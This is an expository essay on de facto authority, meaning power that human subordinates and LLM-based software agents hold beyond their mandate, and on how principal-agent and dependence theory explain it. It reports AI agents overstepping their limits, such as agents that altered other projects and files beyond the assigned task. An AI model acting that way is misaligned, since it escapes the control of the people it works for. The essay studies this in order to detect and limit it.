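# Unofficial authority: how subordinates and software agents gain power beyond their mandate, and how it is detected and limited

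## What it means to hold power without a mandate

De facto authority is power that a person or program acting for someone else can exercise even though no current decision entitles them to it. It occurs wherever one party acts for another, whether in a company, a government department or, now that software carries out whole tasks by itself, a computer system. Economists, sociologists, lawyers and security researchers have each studied part of it, mostly under different names.

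For example, an accounts assistant at a mid-sized company might be allowed to enter suppliers' invoices and prepare payments for a manager to approve. Cash is usually short, so each week some invoices that are due have to wait. At first the manager chooses which ones. Then she starts asking the assistant for suggestions, because the assistant talks to the suppliers all week, and eventually she approves whatever the assistant sends her. After two years, the assistant in practice decides which suppliers get paid each week, though no document records this. If an auditor asked who decides, the manager would say that she does, and the approval log would support her answer.

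Later the clerk leaves, and the company gives the job to a software agent, a program built on a large language model that chooses its own steps and operates other programs to carry them out. The agent gets the clerk's login and an instruction to prepare payments the way the clerk did, and it takes on the clerk's unwritten power along with the job.

### The parties, the mandate and the permissions

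Economists would call the manager the *principal* and the assistant her *agent*. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard definition of this relationship as a contract in which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and delegate some power to decide. The paper stresses that the relationship is general, occurring at every level of management and in universities, unions and government bureaus. The manager is an agent too, since she approves payments for a finance director, who acts for a board. Because a program signs no contract, we use *agent* slightly more broadly here, to mean whoever or whatever does the work.

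The *mandate* is what the principal has decided the agent may do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. Even a thermostat's setting qualifies, because the person who sets it gives the device its task and can change it. Requiring a record seems too strict for offices, where a manager can decide something in conversation, so here any decision by the principal counts, whether or not anyone wrote it down or any system enforces it. The same paper points out that what the principal meant and what the agent took in may differ, and that any difference carries over into the agent's later behaviour. The manager meant the formats and the deadlines by "the way the clerk did", but the program may also copy the clerk's habit of putting one haulage firm first.

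A *permission* is an access right that a system records and enforces, such as the right to read a file or release a payment. Careless translation of a mandate into permissions can make the two differ. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records both limits correctly, but the system then issues a credential that says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and will deliver anything to anyone. The paper's condition for avoiding this is that every effect the controls let through must also be one the approved policy allows. The controls may still block some allowed work, which causes delay but breaks no limit.

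*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states that a prompt assigning a role to an agent may steer it, but does not by itself create an enforced boundary.

*Reach* is everything an agent can bring about, directly or through others. The computer scientists Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro developed the idea in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), adapting Bishop and Snyder's distinction between de jure and de facto transfer of rights. In their example, a program called Alice may read a system file, but a program called Bob may not. If Bob may talk to Alice, and Alice sends him copies of the text, Bob can in effect read the file, though neither program has broken a rule. People can also play Alice's part, as the manager who signs every batch does for the assistant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists influence over the person who holds the decision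 rights among the ways a system's practical power can exceed its formal authority.

### Four sets that do not match

Mandate, permission, actual use and reach are four different sets, and the payments job has something in each gap between them.

| Item | In the mandate | Permission | Actual use | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice | yes | yes | daily | yes |
| Asking the bank why a payment failed | yes | no | never | no |
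| Changing a supplier's bank details | no | yes | never | yes |
| Leaving an invoice out of the week's batch to make a supplier wait | no | yes | weekly | yes |
| Getting money released to a supplier of the assistant's choosing | no | no | weekly | yes |
| Stopping new orders to a supplier | no | no | never | yes |

The manager told the assistant to chase failed payments, but nobody added the assistant to the list of people the bank will speak to. The assistant gained the right to change bank details while covering for a colleague for two weeks, and still has it. Anyone who prepares a batch of payments can choose what goes in it, so the payment system doesn't prevent the assistant from making a supplier wait. The assistant needs the manager's approval to release money, but reliably gets it. The assistant can also stop orders to a supplier by marking it "on hold" in the accounts, because last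 year somebody in purchasing set the ordering system to refuse orders to any supplier with that mark. The assistant has no account on the ordering system and may not know that the mark has this effect.

De facto authority is the part of reach that falls outside the mandate. In the table, this is everything except entering invoices and calling the bank. *De facto permission* is a narrower term for access that works in practice although nobody decided to grant it for its present use. Access to the bank details is a clear example.

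No single record would show an auditor all of this. A log of the past year would show the assistant's weekly choices but not the bank details. A list of permissions would include the bank details but not the order stop or the compliant manager. Zhou and Zhang raise the same problem for tests of software agents: an agent can complete an ordinary run without using its excessive access, so an evaluator has to examine both what the agent did and what unauthorised effects remain possible.

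Other examples of the gap between mandate and permission are easy to find. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the AI agents they work with, then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the entire workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and altered the project's description file. Both agents acted within their permissions. These are recollections from a small group, so they show that this happens but provide little evidence of how often.

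Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant whose case went to the US Supreme Court, had access to a law-enforcement database that department policy allowed him to search only for law-enforcement purposes. According to the law firm Dorsey (2021), he took money from an acquaintance to look up a licence plate. The database returned the result because his login was valid, so he had permission to run the search even though it fell outside his mandate.

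### Why the word "authority" misleads

Economists use "power" to mean control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In its model, a poorly informed superior does best to approve what a subordinate proposes. If a manager signs whatever payment list an assistant prepares, the manager has formal authority over who gets paid on Friday and the assistant has real authority.

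According to *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), the sociologist Max Weber treated power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, and imperative control as the probability that others will obey a command. A formal right to command does not guarantee either.

Security researchers in Miller and Shapiro's tradition use "authority" to mean the effects a program can cause, whether or not anyone gave it the right to cause them. In that sense, the assistant has authority to stop a supplier's orders. An economist would find this strange, because the assistant has never made a decision about orders and may have no information about the connection.

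Specialists disagree about how to define "permission" and "authority". *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), the opening message of a long exchange on a mailing list about this kind of security, complained that the two words are near-synonyms in ordinary English. It proposed that permission mean what a policy allows and authority mean what an actor can really do. Alan Karp, another list member, rejected the first definition. For Karp, permission is the right to call on a service, and authority is whatever effects follow from the call. In Karp's example, only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a web page, yet any visitor can see its contents because the server reads the file and shows it. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets. Under Karp's definitions, authority can also change while every permission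 stays the same, if the service starts to behave differently, as happened when purchasing changed the ordering system.

Miller, who also took part, thought the words were fine and the problem was a missing distinction. Miller compared this to the long period when scientists had one muddled notion for heat and temperature. Matt Rice wanted a neutral word, "ability", because "authority" suggests that somebody authorised something. Rice has the stronger argument, at least for readers outside the field. "Reach" is also neutral, and has the advantage of suggesting effects at a distance.

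"Principal" is also easy to misread. In economics, it means the party for whom the work is done. Zhou and Zhang follow security usage and count users, services and the agents themselves as principals, so the payments program is a principal by their definition.

Courts have also had to decide what "authorized" means. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. In June 2021, the Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse Van Buren's conviction under the Act. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from files, databases or other areas of the computer that are off-limits to them. Under the Act, then, whether access is authorized depends on the person's permissions, not their mandate.

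From here on, "authority" appears with an adjective, except in quotations and where it is a legal term in its own right. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over a decision, whoever has the right to make it. One person can hold both, as the manager did when she still chose the suppliers herself. De facto authority always lacks a mandate, and it includes things the agent could bring about but has never thought of.

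Under *least privilege*, the oldest rule for containing programs, an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs. Miller and Shapiro observe that the original wording leaves open whether to minimise permission or what they call authority, and that the difference is enormous. Taking the bank details away from the assistant would minimise permission but leave the assistant's authority intact, because the manager would still sign every batch.

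### What de facto authority is not

De facto authority differs from theft because it is a standing power that its holder may never use. Van Buren could have run private searches long before anyone offered him money, and so could any honest colleague with the same login. The payments assistant could redirect a supplier's money tomorrow by changing the bank details. Having such a power wrongs nobody, but there is still good reason to remove it.

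Open delegation is different because the principal has decided to grant the power. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe it as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. Had the manager written "you choose the order of payment from now on", the choice would have become part of the mandate, and the assistant would have had to answer for it. However, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority always stays at the top, because a boss can overturn any decision a subordinate makes. Delegation is therefore informal and rests on an understanding that both sides have reason to keep. On that view, even the manager's written note is only a promise not to interfere, but it is still a decision, which is enough for a mandate. It is harder to tell whether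 a mandate exists when the manager has noticed what the assistant does and is content but says nothing. Whether silence amounts to a decision is partly a legal question, and it has no simple answer.

A mandate includes ordinary discretion. The assistant can choose to enter the morning's invoices in alphabetical order without being told to, because delegating a task also delegates choices of that sort. The limits of this discretion are unclear, especially for software agents, because users tend to state a goal and leave the agent to find the steps. A fair test is whether the principal, on learning of the choice, would say that it came with the job. Making a supplier wait three weeks would probably fail this test.

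De facto authority isn't necessarily bad. The assistant knows which supplier will stop delivering if the money is late, and may well choose better than the manager would. Aghion and Tirole treat an increase in the subordinate's real authority as a trade in which the subordinate shows more initiative and the superior loses some control. Some excess power also comes with delegating. In the mailing-list exchange, Rob Meijer gave the example of a borrowed car, which the borrower can drive to the hospital or into a canal, because the owner has no way to lend a car that does only the first. Closer checks cost money, so a sensible principal tolerates some harm from decisions that differ from the ones best for her. Jensen and Meckling call the harm that remains after all worthwhile checking the "residual loss".

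Unofficial power can also arise without anyone wanting it. The clerk never asked to choose the suppliers, but did so because the manager was busy. *The Authority Resolution Framework* holds that AI agents, unlike people, have no tendency of their own to open a gap between formal authority and actual compliance, and that the important gap moves to whoever designs and configures them. The second claim is plausible. A technician who sets the payments program to take the oldest invoices first has decided which suppliers wait, perhaps without realising it. The first claim is less reassuring than it seems, because access can exceed a mandate without any such tendency, as when a login still works after someone has finished covering for a colleague for two weeks.

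Subordinates and software agents can gain this kind of power in several ways. One is through information, since a manager who knows less about the invoices than the assistant will tend to sign what the assistant proposes. Another is through dependence, since a company in which only one person can run the Friday payments has to keep that person content. Subordinates and agents also keep access they no longer need when nobody is responsible for withdrawing it. Managers who have approved a few hundred harmless requests start to approve new ones out of habit. Permissions that look modest individually can add up to more access than anyone would have granted at once. A software agent chooses its own tools, and may choose a more powerful one than the task needs. The law sometimes treats a practice that the principal has long tolerated as full authority, so the company can be bound by what the assistant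 agreed with a supplier.

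## Why superiors approve what they cannot check

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager's best choice can be to approve whatever an assistant sends her. She can even gain from being too busy to check.

### The model

A principal hires an agent to find a project and carry it out. Several projects are possible, and at first they look alike. The principal can choose one or none. In the payments job, a project is a list of the suppliers to pay this week. The manager's best list gives her a profit *B*. The assistant's best list gives the assistant a private benefit *b*, such as a week with fewer angry phone calls. These lists may differ, because the supplier who complains most is not always the one the company most needs to keep.

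Two numbers, α and β, measure how well the parties' interests match. The manager gets α*B* on average if the assistant's favourite list goes out, and the assistant gets β*b* on average if the manager's favourite does. In the simplest case, only two lists are worth considering, and α and β both equal the chance that the manager and the assistant prefer the same one.

Neither party knows at the start what any list is worth. The manager chooses an effort *E*, which is also the probability that she finds out, and bears a cost g_P(*E*). The assistant chooses an effort *e* in the same way, at a cost g_A(*e*). Each of them learns either everything or nothing, which leaves three cases:

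- If the manager learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, whatever the assistant suggests.
- If only the assistant learns them, the assistant proposes its own favourite and the manager approves it.
- If neither learns anything, no list goes out. At least one list is so bad, perhaps because it leaves out the firm whose deliveries keep the factory running, that guessing would be worse than waiting.

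In the second case the manager approves because the proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, while any list she picked herself would be a guess. The agent then has real authority, and this happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The payoffs are:

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e)$$

In each line, the first term covers the weeks when the manager knows enough to choose, the second covers the weeks when the assistant in effect chooses, and the third is the cost of finding out.

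Formal authority can still help a manager who knows nothing. Suppose one of the lists would lose her money, and the assistant can prove which one. She can refuse to sign until the assistant shows that the proposed list is not that one. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility in a footnote. It depends on evidence that the manager can easily verify, and she cannot easily verify an assistant's sense of which supplier is about to lose patience.

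Each party's effort depends on the other's. The manager gains less from finding out for herself when the assistant is likely to bring her a decent proposal anyway, so she raises *E* only until its marginal cost equals (1 − α*e*)*B*. The assistant's effort makes a difference only in weeks when the manager has learned nothing, so the assistant tries less hard to find out the more she checks, raising *e* until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*.

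In ordinary supervision, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax fraud, and more checking makes people behave better. Aghion and Tirole themselves distinguish such cases from their model. The model applies when the manager needs the assistant to discover something, such as which supplier should wait. It gives her no reason to stop checking whether the assistant has changed a supplier's bank details.

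### An overloaded manager

For example, let *B* and *b* both equal 1 and let α be 0.6, so the assistant's favourite list is worth 60% as much to the manager as the best one. Suppose effort lowers the assistant's payoff by *e*²/2 and the manager's by *cE*²/2, where a larger *c* means a busier manager. The two conditions become *e* = 1 − *E* and 1 − 0.6*e* = *cE*, which together give *E* = 0.4/(*c* − 0.6).

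| | Manager with some time (*c* = 2) | Overloaded manager (*c* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the manager finds out, *E* | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Chance that the assistant finds out, *e* | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Weeks in which the assistant decides | 51% | 78% |
| Weeks in which no list goes out | 20% | 10% |
| Manager's payoff | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Manager's payoff if α is really 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The manager is better off when checking is twice as hard. She gets her favourite list less often, but the assistant prepares more thoroughly, half as many weeks pass without a list, and she puts in less effort.

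In the last row, the manager has misjudged the assistant. Both behave as before, but the assistant's favourite list is worth only a tenth as much to her as the best one. Overload then cuts her payoff by a third. Her mistake about α explains little of this loss. If both sides knew that α was 0.1, she would check more, but her payoff would still fall from 0.28 to 0.18 as *c* doubled. In this example, doubling *c* from 2 to 4 helps her only if α is above about 0.4.

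The cost *c* can also stand for the number of people she supervises. If the cost depends on her total effort across all of them, going from one assistant to two changes her checking as much as doubling *c* does, and raises her payoff per assistant from 0.51 to 0.56. Aghion and Tirole call a firm overloaded when one more employee would reduce its profit if everyone's effort stayed the same. They show that in their model a firm of the best size is always overloaded, because an extra employee takes up the boss's time, which makes the others work harder.

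With α at 0.6, the manager would do best if she never checked, because the assistant would then always find out and she would get 0.60. But she can't credibly promise this. Once the assistant is working that hard, a manager with *c* = 2 gains by checking a little (she would choose an *E* of 0.2), and the assistant, expecting this, works less. Aghion and Tirole give the example of a superior who would prefer to commit to playing golf, but nobody would believe her. Having too many subordinates is a more believable way to commit to checking less.

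Giving up the right to decide would also bring her 0.60 in this example, though the exact figure depends on the simple cost functions, which let the assistant become certain of finding out. But if α were 0.1, she would get only 0.10, compared with 0.26 if she had kept the right and some time to use it. A manager therefore has good reason to keep formal authority that she rarely exercises. When Aghion and Tirole examine what increases a subordinate's real authority, they assume that full delegation is too dangerous, for instance because the agent could occasionally impose a very bad decision.

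Real authority also gives the assistant a reason to keep the manager ignorant. If the assistant tells her something that makes checking quicker, such as which five suppliers are worth looking at, she is more likely to choose the list herself. The assistant gains from that only if β is greater than *e*, meaning that a week in which the manager chooses is worth more to the assistant than a week in which she knows nothing. With β at 0.8, the assistant would tell a manager with some time, because *e* is 0.71, but would keep quiet with an overloaded manager, because *e* is 0.88 and an assistant who already makes most of the decisions has more to lose by sharing.

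### Deadlines, bonuses and divided oversight

Overload is one of several conditions that Aghion and Tirole find can shift real authority downwards while formal authority stays where it is.

Urgency is the most familiar reason to approve without checking. In this version of the model, the manager starts checking only after the assistant has made a proposal, and each hour of checking delays the benefit. Suppose the first hour gives her a 10% chance of discovering the best choice. If α is 0.6 and we ignore interest, she should approve at once if the decision will matter for less than 15 hours. If α is 0.1, that limit falls to just over one hour. An assistant whose favourite list is bad for the manager may therefore want to send it late on Friday. Aghion and Tirole add that the lateness might make her suspicious, but they don't analyse this case.

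Their abstract also mentions "lenient rules", and two arrangements in the paper fit that description. Under the first, the agent acts without approval, and the principal can stop the project afterwards but takes a loss by doing so. She stops it only when leaving it alone would bring her a larger loss, so the agent's less harmful projects continue. Under the second, several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene.

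Better measurement of results also lets the assistant decide more often. If the company can tell afterwards whether a list was good, it can pay the assistant a bonus for good lists. The assistant then works harder, and the manager has less reason to check, partly because she is more likely to receive a proposal and partly because the bonus comes out of her profit. In the example with *c* = 2, a bonus of a fifth of *B* would raise the share of weeks in which the assistant decides from 51% to about 75%, if the assistant values money as the manager does. The bonus would also cost her more than it brought in. Aghion and Tirole connect this with General Electric in the 1980s, where head office left the managers of long-established businesses largely alone and relied on budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

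Sharing oversight can weaken it. Suppose two partners split the profit equally and either can check the list, but each hopes the other will do it. With *c* = 2 for both, the chance that at least one of them finds out falls to 22%, from 29% with a single owner, and the assistant decides in 61% of weeks. The result can reverse if the effort of checking rises very steeply, because two people who each check a little may then learn more than one who tries to check a lot. The effect is also less clear when superiors want different things. They may check more because they distrust each other's recommendations, or the agent may play one off against another.

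### Promises not to overrule

Aghion and Tirole also count reputation among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. A superior may know that she would prefer another list but approve the assistant's anyway, so that assistants keep making the effort. An auditor could not tell this from rubber-stamping by looking at the approval log. If the manager suddenly had time to read the lists, she would begin to object if she had been approving them out of ignorance, but not if she had been keeping a promise.

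Baker and colleagues argue that all delegation inside a firm rests on such promises. If they are right, a subordinate's decision rights are only on loan. Economists call this kind of understanding a relational contract. Courts don't enforce it, so it lasts only as long as both sides gain from it.

Suppose the manager has promised to let the assistant choose. One week she happens to see that a different list would be better for her by an amount *G*. If she overrules the assistant she gains *G* now, but the assistant stops believing her and goes back to working as if she might intervene at any time. Let *V*₁ be her payoff per week while the assistant believes the promise and *V*₀ her payoff afterwards. Let *r* be the rate at which she discounts the future from one week to the next, including the chance that one of them leaves. She keeps the promise if:

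$$G \le \frac{V_1 - V_0}{r}$$

In the worked example, the manager gets 0.60 a week with a promise that the assistant believes and 0.51 without one. If only two lists are worth considering, the most she can gain by overruling is the whole of *B*, or 1, so she keeps the promise as long as *r* is below about 9%. Almost any manager would meet this condition for weekly payments. The same promise might fail for a decision that comes up once a year, because the ordinary cost of capital plus the chance that someone changes jobs is then close to 9%.

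Large stakes also make the promise harder to keep. If one week's list contained a mistake worth ten times *B*, she would keep the promise only if *r* were below 0.9% a week, so a manager who expected to leave within about two years would intervene. A sensible promise makes an exception for such cases, and Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who becomes known for intervening in important matters and leaving the rest alone.

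Information also changes the temptation to break a promise. Baker and colleagues compare settings in which the parties know different things, and find that decisions differ partly for this reason. A manager who never sees what she is giving up has no trouble keeping her word. If the company installs a dashboard that ranks the suppliers for her every Friday, she will see what she is giving up, and the assistant may lose a freedom that nobody meant to withdraw.

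While a promise of this kind lasts, the assistant's choices are within its mandate. Rubber-stamping doesn't extend the mandate in this way, because the manager has never decided to let the assistant choose.

### A test with cards

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the model into a computer game for 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and the other 33 paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to pick a card or give that right to the agent. Each player then chose how large a chance of seeing all the cards to buy, at a cost that rose with the square of that chance. The player without the right to pick could recommend one card. In the main sessions, people played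 ten rounds, each with a new partner drawn at random.

The experimenters set what each player earned from the other's favourite card at either 20 or 35 points, which corresponds to changing α and β.

The results matched the model's account of unchecked approval almost exactly. Principals who kept the right to choose but had not seen the cards followed the agent's recommendation 94% of the time. Agents who were given the right but had not seen the cards followed the principal's recommendation 97% of the time. Principals who kept the right and had seen the cards always chose their own favourite.

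The players were much less willing to give the right away. When the agent's favourite card earned the principal 35 points, a principal who cared only about points should always have handed over the choice. Principals did so in 36% of rounds in one version and 43% in another, although those who did earned 30% and 45% more, respectively. Longer play raised the rate only somewhat. In a 50-round version with a stronger incentive to delegate, principals still handed over the choice in only 57% of the last 25 rounds.

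Fehr and colleagues trace part of this reluctance to a dislike of being overruled when one could have kept the decision. Some principals delegated the choice, saw the cards anyway and then watched the agent pick a different card from the one they favored. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had earned the same but had not seen the cards. When the experimenters prevented the player without the choice from seeing the cards or making a recommendation, so that this disappointment could not occur, 67% of principals delegated, compared with 41% in a similar version where it could.

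Principals also made more effort than the model predicted, and agents made less. In the version where each player's favourite paid the other only 20 points, the model predicted that principals who kept the choice would buy a 55% chance of seeing the cards and agents a 25% chance. On average, principals bought a 66% chance and agents 14%. In about half the cases agents bought no chance at all, even though the first few percentage points cost almost nothing. At those averages, agents would have had real authority in about 5% of rounds, compared with the 11% the model predicted.

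When people keep the right to decide but follow advice they cannot check, they give the adviser real authority without a mandate. Principals in the experiment did both, but they also checked more than the model predicts, which works against the adviser's authority. Which effect is stronger in an office probably depends on workload, which the experiment did not vary. Each principal had one agent and no other tasks.

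The experiment's design also contributed to the high approval rates. An agent who had seen the cards did best by recommending one that paid the principal at least 20 points, twice as much as the safe card. The principal knew this, so following the advice was close to risk-free. Outside the experiment, a manager rarely knows how far an assistant's interests differ from hers, and some proposals would do her real harm. Participants also changed partners each round, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular person, and the experiment did not test the theory of informal promises. High approval rates elsewhere, including those measured for AI agents, may come more from habit than from this kind of calculation.

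### A test with government purchases

The second test took place in working government offices. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers buy supplies for public offices, and monitors have to approve the purchases. To compare two changes, the experiment moved some decision rights from the monitors to the officers and separately offered officers financial rewards for good performance.

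Greater autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. Prices fell more where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall and worked mainly where the monitor did not cause delays. Officers with more autonomy also spent more time on procurement, as the model predicts.

This is good evidence that a superior's power to intervene can be expensive, and the effect is remarkably large for a change that only moved the right to decide. But the experiment differs in an important way from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a single principal owns the profit and does the checking. In Punjab, the government paid for the purchases, while the monitors who did the checking had interests of their own. Bandiera and colleagues found the largest gains where those monitors were slowest, which suggests that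 much of the benefit came from taking decisions away from poor supervisors. Gains should be smaller in an office with a prompt and competent manager.

The reform was also official, and both the officers and the monitors knew what the officers could now decide. The experiment tested formal delegation, so we can't tell from its results whether an officer whose monitor had stopped reading the files would have bought equally well. Such an officer would have had the same freedom in practice but could have lost it at any moment, and the model predicts less effort from someone in that position.

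### When unofficial authority benefits the principal

Together, the model and the two experiments provide reasonable support for leaving some de facto authority alone. The manager gets better-prepared lists, fewer missed weeks and more time for other work, and she keeps the right to step in. This argument holds only if the assistant's interests are fairly close to hers, the company can survive the worst decision the assistant could make, and the assistant works harder when she interferes less.

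The third condition is doubtful once the company replaces the clerk with a program. A clerk may stop preparing carefully if the manager keeps choosing a different list, but a payments program searches the invoices as thoroughly as its instructions and computing budget allow, however often she overrides it. If *e* stays at 0.71 whatever the manager does, doubling her cost of checking lowers her payoff from 0.51 to 0.47, whereas with the clerk it rose to 0.56. The program decides more often, in 61% of weeks, but she gets no extra effort in return. Overload that was harmless or even useful with a person can therefore hurt the manager when software does the work, even if the program's interests match hers as well as the clerk's did.

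The first condition is difficult for an overloaded manager to verify. If she approves lists without learning what they were worth, she cannot tell from the approvals whether α is 0.6 or 0.1. She could learn more by reviewing a few batches after the money has been paid. In the model, the assistant loses motivation only when the manager replaces the assistant's list with her own, so a review that leaves past payments alone need not reduce the assistant's effort.

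## How dependence gives power to those who run the routine

A manager who knew the suppliers as well as her assistant does might still be unable to overrule the assistant. If nobody else can run the Friday payments, dozens of suppliers would go unpaid if the assistant resigned or slowed down. That can give the assistant influence over decisions unrelated to invoices. Unlike the power in Aghion and Tirole's model, this power comes from the company's dependence on the assistant, so teaching the manager about suppliers would not remove it.

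### What makes junior staff hard to do without

The sociologist David Mechanic examined this kind of power in *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962). Secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates rank near the bottom of their organisations but can have a good deal of power. Mechanic traced this power to their access to and control over people, information and "instrumentalities", roughly the equipment and other means of getting work done. The payments assistant has some of each. Suppliers ring the assistant first, only the assistant remembers which invoices are in dispute, and the assistant holds the login that prepares payments.

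Some of the conditions Mechanic lists concern the person, such as effort, interest, skill and willingness to use power. A manager who finds the payment run tedious will gladly leave it, along with many small decisions, to someone who takes an interest in it. Other conditions concern the position. Long service helps, because after ten years the assistant knows whom to call at the bank. A central place in the flow of work also helps, because a delay there holds up many other people. The last condition is how hard the person would be to replace.

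In the same year, Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, reduced all this to one rule:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends more on A the more B wants something A can provide or block, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. The cost of the alternative also matters. If a bank would take over the payments only for an enormous fee, the manager still depends heavily on whoever handles them now. Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to later research.

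The rule applies in both directions. Suppose the assistant's sudden departure would cost the company $20,000 in late fees and temporary staff, while losing the job would cost the assistant $8,000 in wages. If these sums roughly measure dependence, the assistant has what Emerson calls a power advantage, here worth $12,000. The manager still has power over the assistant, who would put up with a lot to avoid losing $8,000. Even if the two sums were equal, each side could still get a lot from the other.

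Emerson defines A's power over B as the resistance from B that A could overcome, so A has power even when A demands nothing. The definition also doesn't limit power to the matter that created the dependence. In Emerson's example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw them into crime. Similarly, an assistant whom the company needs to handle payments could use that dependence to refuse to move offices.

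The weaker party may also come to want what the stronger one demands, which Emerson calls cost reduction. A manager who can't stop the assistant from paying one haulage firm first may persuade herself that the firm deserves it. An auditor would then find that she sincerely agrees with the assistant's choices, though the company depends on the assistant as much as before.

Max Weber had already pointed out in *Economy and Society* (1922) that being indispensable is not enough to give people power, since slaves had none even in economies that ran on their labour. Emerson's rule can explain this, because an owner could usually replace any one slave, while each slave depended on the owner for survival. Weber put more weight on expert knowledge. He argued that a political master is an amateur compared with trained officials, who protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret.

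### The breakdowns in the tobacco factories

The sociologist Michel Crozier found workers with this kind of power in France's state tobacco monopoly. *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a teaching case based on that research, describes thirty factories in which impersonal rules covered almost everything. Seniority determined who got a vacant job and, if nobody wanted it, who had to take it. A workshop had between 60 and 120 production workers, mostly women, under a shop head who was really a foreman. It also had about a dozen skilled maintenance workers, who reported to the factory's technical engineer and each had sole charge of three machines.

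The factory also had rules for breakdowns. If a machine stopped for less than an hour and a half, its workers had to make up the lost output afterwards. If it stopped for longer, the factory sent them to duller, worse-paid work in an annex or moved them to other machines by seniority. What happened to the workers therefore depended on how long the repair took, which no rule could fix. That was up to one maintenance worker, and the production workers had nobody else to ask.

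The maintenance workers treated the production workers as their own subordinates and often interfered in their work, though they had no formal authority over them. Only 33% of production workers said the maintenance workers did what they could to repair machines quickly, and 45% said they didn't have enough to do. Production workers were more guarded about the individual they relied on. While 84% said they got on well with their own maintenance worker, only 52% thought their colleagues did. When researchers asked the shop heads whether the maintenance workers undermined their authority, 17% said yes, and the rest gave evasive answers or refused to reply.

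These answers fit Emerson's account well, but nobody timed the repairs, so they don't show that anyone worked slowly on purpose. Some of the maintenance workers' power may also have come from holding the responsible posts in both unions, to which 75% of production workers belonged.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), Crozier concludes from the case that people who control a source of uncertainty have power over everyone it affects, and that they have more power when nearly everything else is predictable. Other staff resent this and press for more rules and more central control. But new rules leave fewer uncertainties, which strengthens whoever controls those that remain. A company could make its assistant more powerful by writing a rule for every ordinary invoice and leaving only the disputed ones to the assistant.

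Experts therefore have a reason to keep their work obscure. Crozier's *O Fenômeno Burocrático* (1981 Brazilian edition) describes an irresistible tendency to become indispensable, keep private arrangements secret and make the basis of one's power look uncertain or even irrational to others.

### Tests on departments

Power is easy to explain by dependence after the event, because almost anyone who turns out to be powerful must have had something others needed. To test the idea, a researcher has to measure dependence and power separately.

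*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) argues that a department is powerful if it copes with uncertainty for other departments, if nobody else could easily do its work, and if that work is central to the organisation. Power comes from the combination of these conditions, so a legal department that settles alarming disputes would have little power if any outside law firm could settle them equally well.

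The group tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, chosen because each had the same easily understood set of departments. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalled that the project "worked" and gave clear results, though he was judging a project he had proposed. Later evidence is more mixed. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* reports that executives had high power if they coped with the main demand their industry's environment placed on the firm.

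*Power within organizations* (2012) describes a result that seems to contradict this theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow expected research departments to be especially powerful in firms whose work was unpredictable, since those firms relied on them to solve new problems, but he found that they were not. The theory can still be consistent with this result if the research departments faced a lot of uncertainty without reducing it for anyone else. A sales department that brings in orders every month reduces uncertainty for the whole firm, whereas a laboratory may add to it. But that explanation was proposed after the result was known, and a powerful department may also be good at persuading everyone that its own problems are the crucial ones.

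Dependence is a useful guide to where unofficial power is likely to be, but we wouldn't trust it to rank people or departments precisely.

### The San Francisco network

In July 2008 the city of San Francisco found that it could not administer its computer network, because only one employee had the passwords. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

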